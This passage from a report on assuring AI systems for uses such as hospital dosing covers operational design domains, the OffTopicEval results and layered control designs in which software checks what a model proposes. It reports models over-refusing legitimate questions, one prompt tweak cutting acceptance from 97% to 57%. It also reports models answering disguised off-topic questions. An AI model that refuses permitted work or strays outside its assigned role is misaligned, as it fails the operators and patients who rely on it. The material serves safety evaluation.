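A less drastic approach is to approve a model for one application at a time. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes that every application have an operational design domain, a written description of the conditions under which the system should work properly. The idea comes from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general model for every conceivable task, and that aviation authorities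 similarly certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

Khlaaf's description has five categories. The right-hand column applies them to an imaginary hospital assistant that looks up doses.

| Category | What it covers | Dose assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field and intended use | Maximum doses from one approved list |
| Users | Everyone who uses, builds, corrects or is affected by the system | Ward nurses, a reviewing pharmacist, patients |
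| Vector | The parts and connections through which harm could arise | The dose list, the model version, the question form |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that the system might treat worse | Age, pregnancy, disability |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose or expose | Patient records, staff time, money |

Assessors then work through combinations of these categories and record what could go wrong. They rate each hazard by severity, from minor to catastrophic, and by frequency, from improbable to frequent. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin-cancer classifier may miss a cancer on non-white skin because its training data do not properly represent some groups of patients. Khlaaf rates this hazard as critical and probable. After developers add safeguards, the assessors rate the hazards again and repeat the process until no unacceptable risk remains.

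This method can uncover dangers even when a system does what its designers intended. A dose assistant could copy every entry correctly and still harm patients with kidney disease if the approved list gave only the ordinary maximum dose. Khlaaf therefore objects to treating a system as safe just because it meets its specification.

An operational design domain sets the conditions of an operating limit, but not the bound on failures. Khlaaf leaves estimating probabilities to other work, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf also warns against using failure rates from hardware, because parts wear out at random, whereas software fails systematically whenever it meets the conditions that expose a flaw. A failure rate for a language model is therefore meaningful only for a stated mix of questions. Once a hospital has written down that mix, it can test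 the model on a sample of those questions or use a numerical certificate of the kind Levy and Perl propose.

### Whether models stay within an assigned domain

A written limit on a model's domain offers little protection if the model answers questions outside it. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this by giving them 21 roles, such as a bank helper or a medical scheduling assistant. The instructions for each role listed what the assistant should and should not do, gave examples and supplied a standard refusal.

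For each role, the researchers used 50 suitable questions and 3,351 factual questions from unrelated fields, in English, Chinese and Hindi. They then had another model reword the unrelated questions to look as if they belonged to the role. The overall score is the harmonic mean of *A*, the share of suitable questions that the model accepts, and *R*, the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions:

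score = 2AR / (A + R)

A model that refuses everything scores zero, and so does one that accepts everything. The table gives selected results for English.

| Model | Suitable questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
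| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

Mistral scored highest of the three openly available models in the table, but it refused more than a quarter of the questions it was supposed to answer. If 50 of a hospital's 1,000 questions were off-topic, GPT-5 would wrongly accept about 1 of the 50 when they were plain and about 18 when they were disguised. Nurses have no reason to disguise a question, but they might ask about a drug in the middle of a scheduling request, which could have a similar effect.

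A model that accepts one disguised off-topic question may then refuse fewer off-topic questions. Llama-3.3 and Mistral were each given the role of a personnel assistant. After accepting a disguised question, Llama-3.3 refused 53.0% of plain off-topic questions, down from 99.6%. Mistral still refused 99.3% of the plain questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 92.9% to 29.2%. Software that starts a new conversation for each task would prevent an earlier mistake from affecting later answers.

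Simple additions to the prompt helped some models and harmed others. A reminder to focus on the assigned role raised Llama-3.3's score from 53.9 to 95.0. The same reminder cut the share of suitable questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted from 97% to 57%, and the model's score fell. Reasoning in writing lowered the scores of five Qwen models and raised those of two others. A hospital would therefore have to test its own combination of model and instructions.

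All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may stay within their roles more reliably. The test also doesn't check whether answers to suitable questions are correct, so a model could get a perfect score and still give wrong answers inside its domain. A hospital would need to measure those errors separately.

### Letting the model advise and software decide

Another approach leaves the final decision to a person or to conventional software. If a person decides, the outcome depends on the share of errors the person misses. Software can apply a fixed rule every time. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, argue that a model should only propose actions, while a separate system with hard constraints decides whether to allow them. For example, a scheduling program can make it impossible to assign two patients to one bed, whatever the model proposes. Instructions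 in a prompt are not enough, because nothing forces a model to follow them.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides this control into three layers because different information becomes available at different times. In the paper's example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if needed, without disturbing anyone's rest.

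1. The user layer checks the model's plan before the robot observes its surroundings. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water or enters a room during a rest period.
2. The operational layer uses sensor data to check whether conditions are within the operational design domain. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way, and it limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor.
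3. The functional layer controls the movements as they happen. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm.

If a lower layer meets a problem, such as rearranged furniture in Room 18, it reports back so that the system can revise the plan. Each layer has a contract. If the layer's assumption holds, the layer guarantees a stated property with a certain probability. Each guarantee supplies the assumption of the next layer. Let *p*_U, *p*_O and *p*_F be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. Then:

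P(safe) = p_U · p_O|U · p_F|OU

P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

In the first formula, *p*_O|U is the probability that the operational guarantee holds when the user guarantee does, and *p*_F|OU is the probability that the functional guarantee holds when the other two do. The second formula needs only the separate probability of each guarantee. If each is 99%, the whole system is safe at least 97% of the time.

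The three layers check different things, so they don't act as backups for one another, and in the worst case their failure probabilities add up. To guarantee at most 1 failure in 1,000 runs in that case, each layer's failure rate could be at most 1 in 3,000. By the rule of three, each layer would need about 9,000 test runs without a failure, before any correction for testing three layers at once.

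Bensalem and colleagues also give a supposedly tighter lower bound, which adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together. But that formula gives an upper bound, because it omits the correction for all three layers failing at once. If all three fail together in 1% of runs and there are no other failures, the formula puts safety at 100%, although the true figure is 99%. This case matters because one language model may support several layers, and a single error could make them all fail.

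The researchers acknowledge that nobody can yet derive the probabilities for agents based on language models. Testers must estimate them from recorded runs, but each step in a run depends on earlier ones, so the standard formulas for independent trials don't apply. A new version of the model would require new estimates. The checks could also be too slow for systems that must react quickly. A very cautious layer could meet its contract by blocking every action.

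The design can still provide strong protection against unsafe physical actions, because software can measure speed and force, but it offers less protection against false statements. If the robot reports that the resident in Room 12 has drunk enough water, limits on speed and force can't show whether the report is true. A hospital would need to check it against another source, such as a record of how much the resident drank.

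### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, which it defines mainly by their purpose. These include systems that help judges research and apply the law, systems that triage emergency patients, and many medical devices that use AI. They do not include a research tool that a law firm uses for its own cases. The Act also exempts systems built exclusively for military purposes, so it does not address Cummings's main concern.

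Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 9, they must test the system against measures and probability thresholds they set in advance.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's intended purpose, the accuracy users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Article 14 requires human oversight, and the people responsible for it must be able to remain aware of automation bias.

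These rules come close to requiring an operating limit, since providers must publish both the intended use and a measure of accuracy. But the Act does not set a maximum error rate, and a model with high average accuracy can still fail often on a particular group of questions. Providers must describe only the circumstances that they know about or could foresee, but language models also make errors in situations where nobody expected them. The Act also does not require anyone to explain how a model's weights produce its answers.

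The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as courts and emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Until then, a hospital that wants accuracy figures for the kinds of questions it asks can demand them in its contract with the provider or measure accuracy itself.
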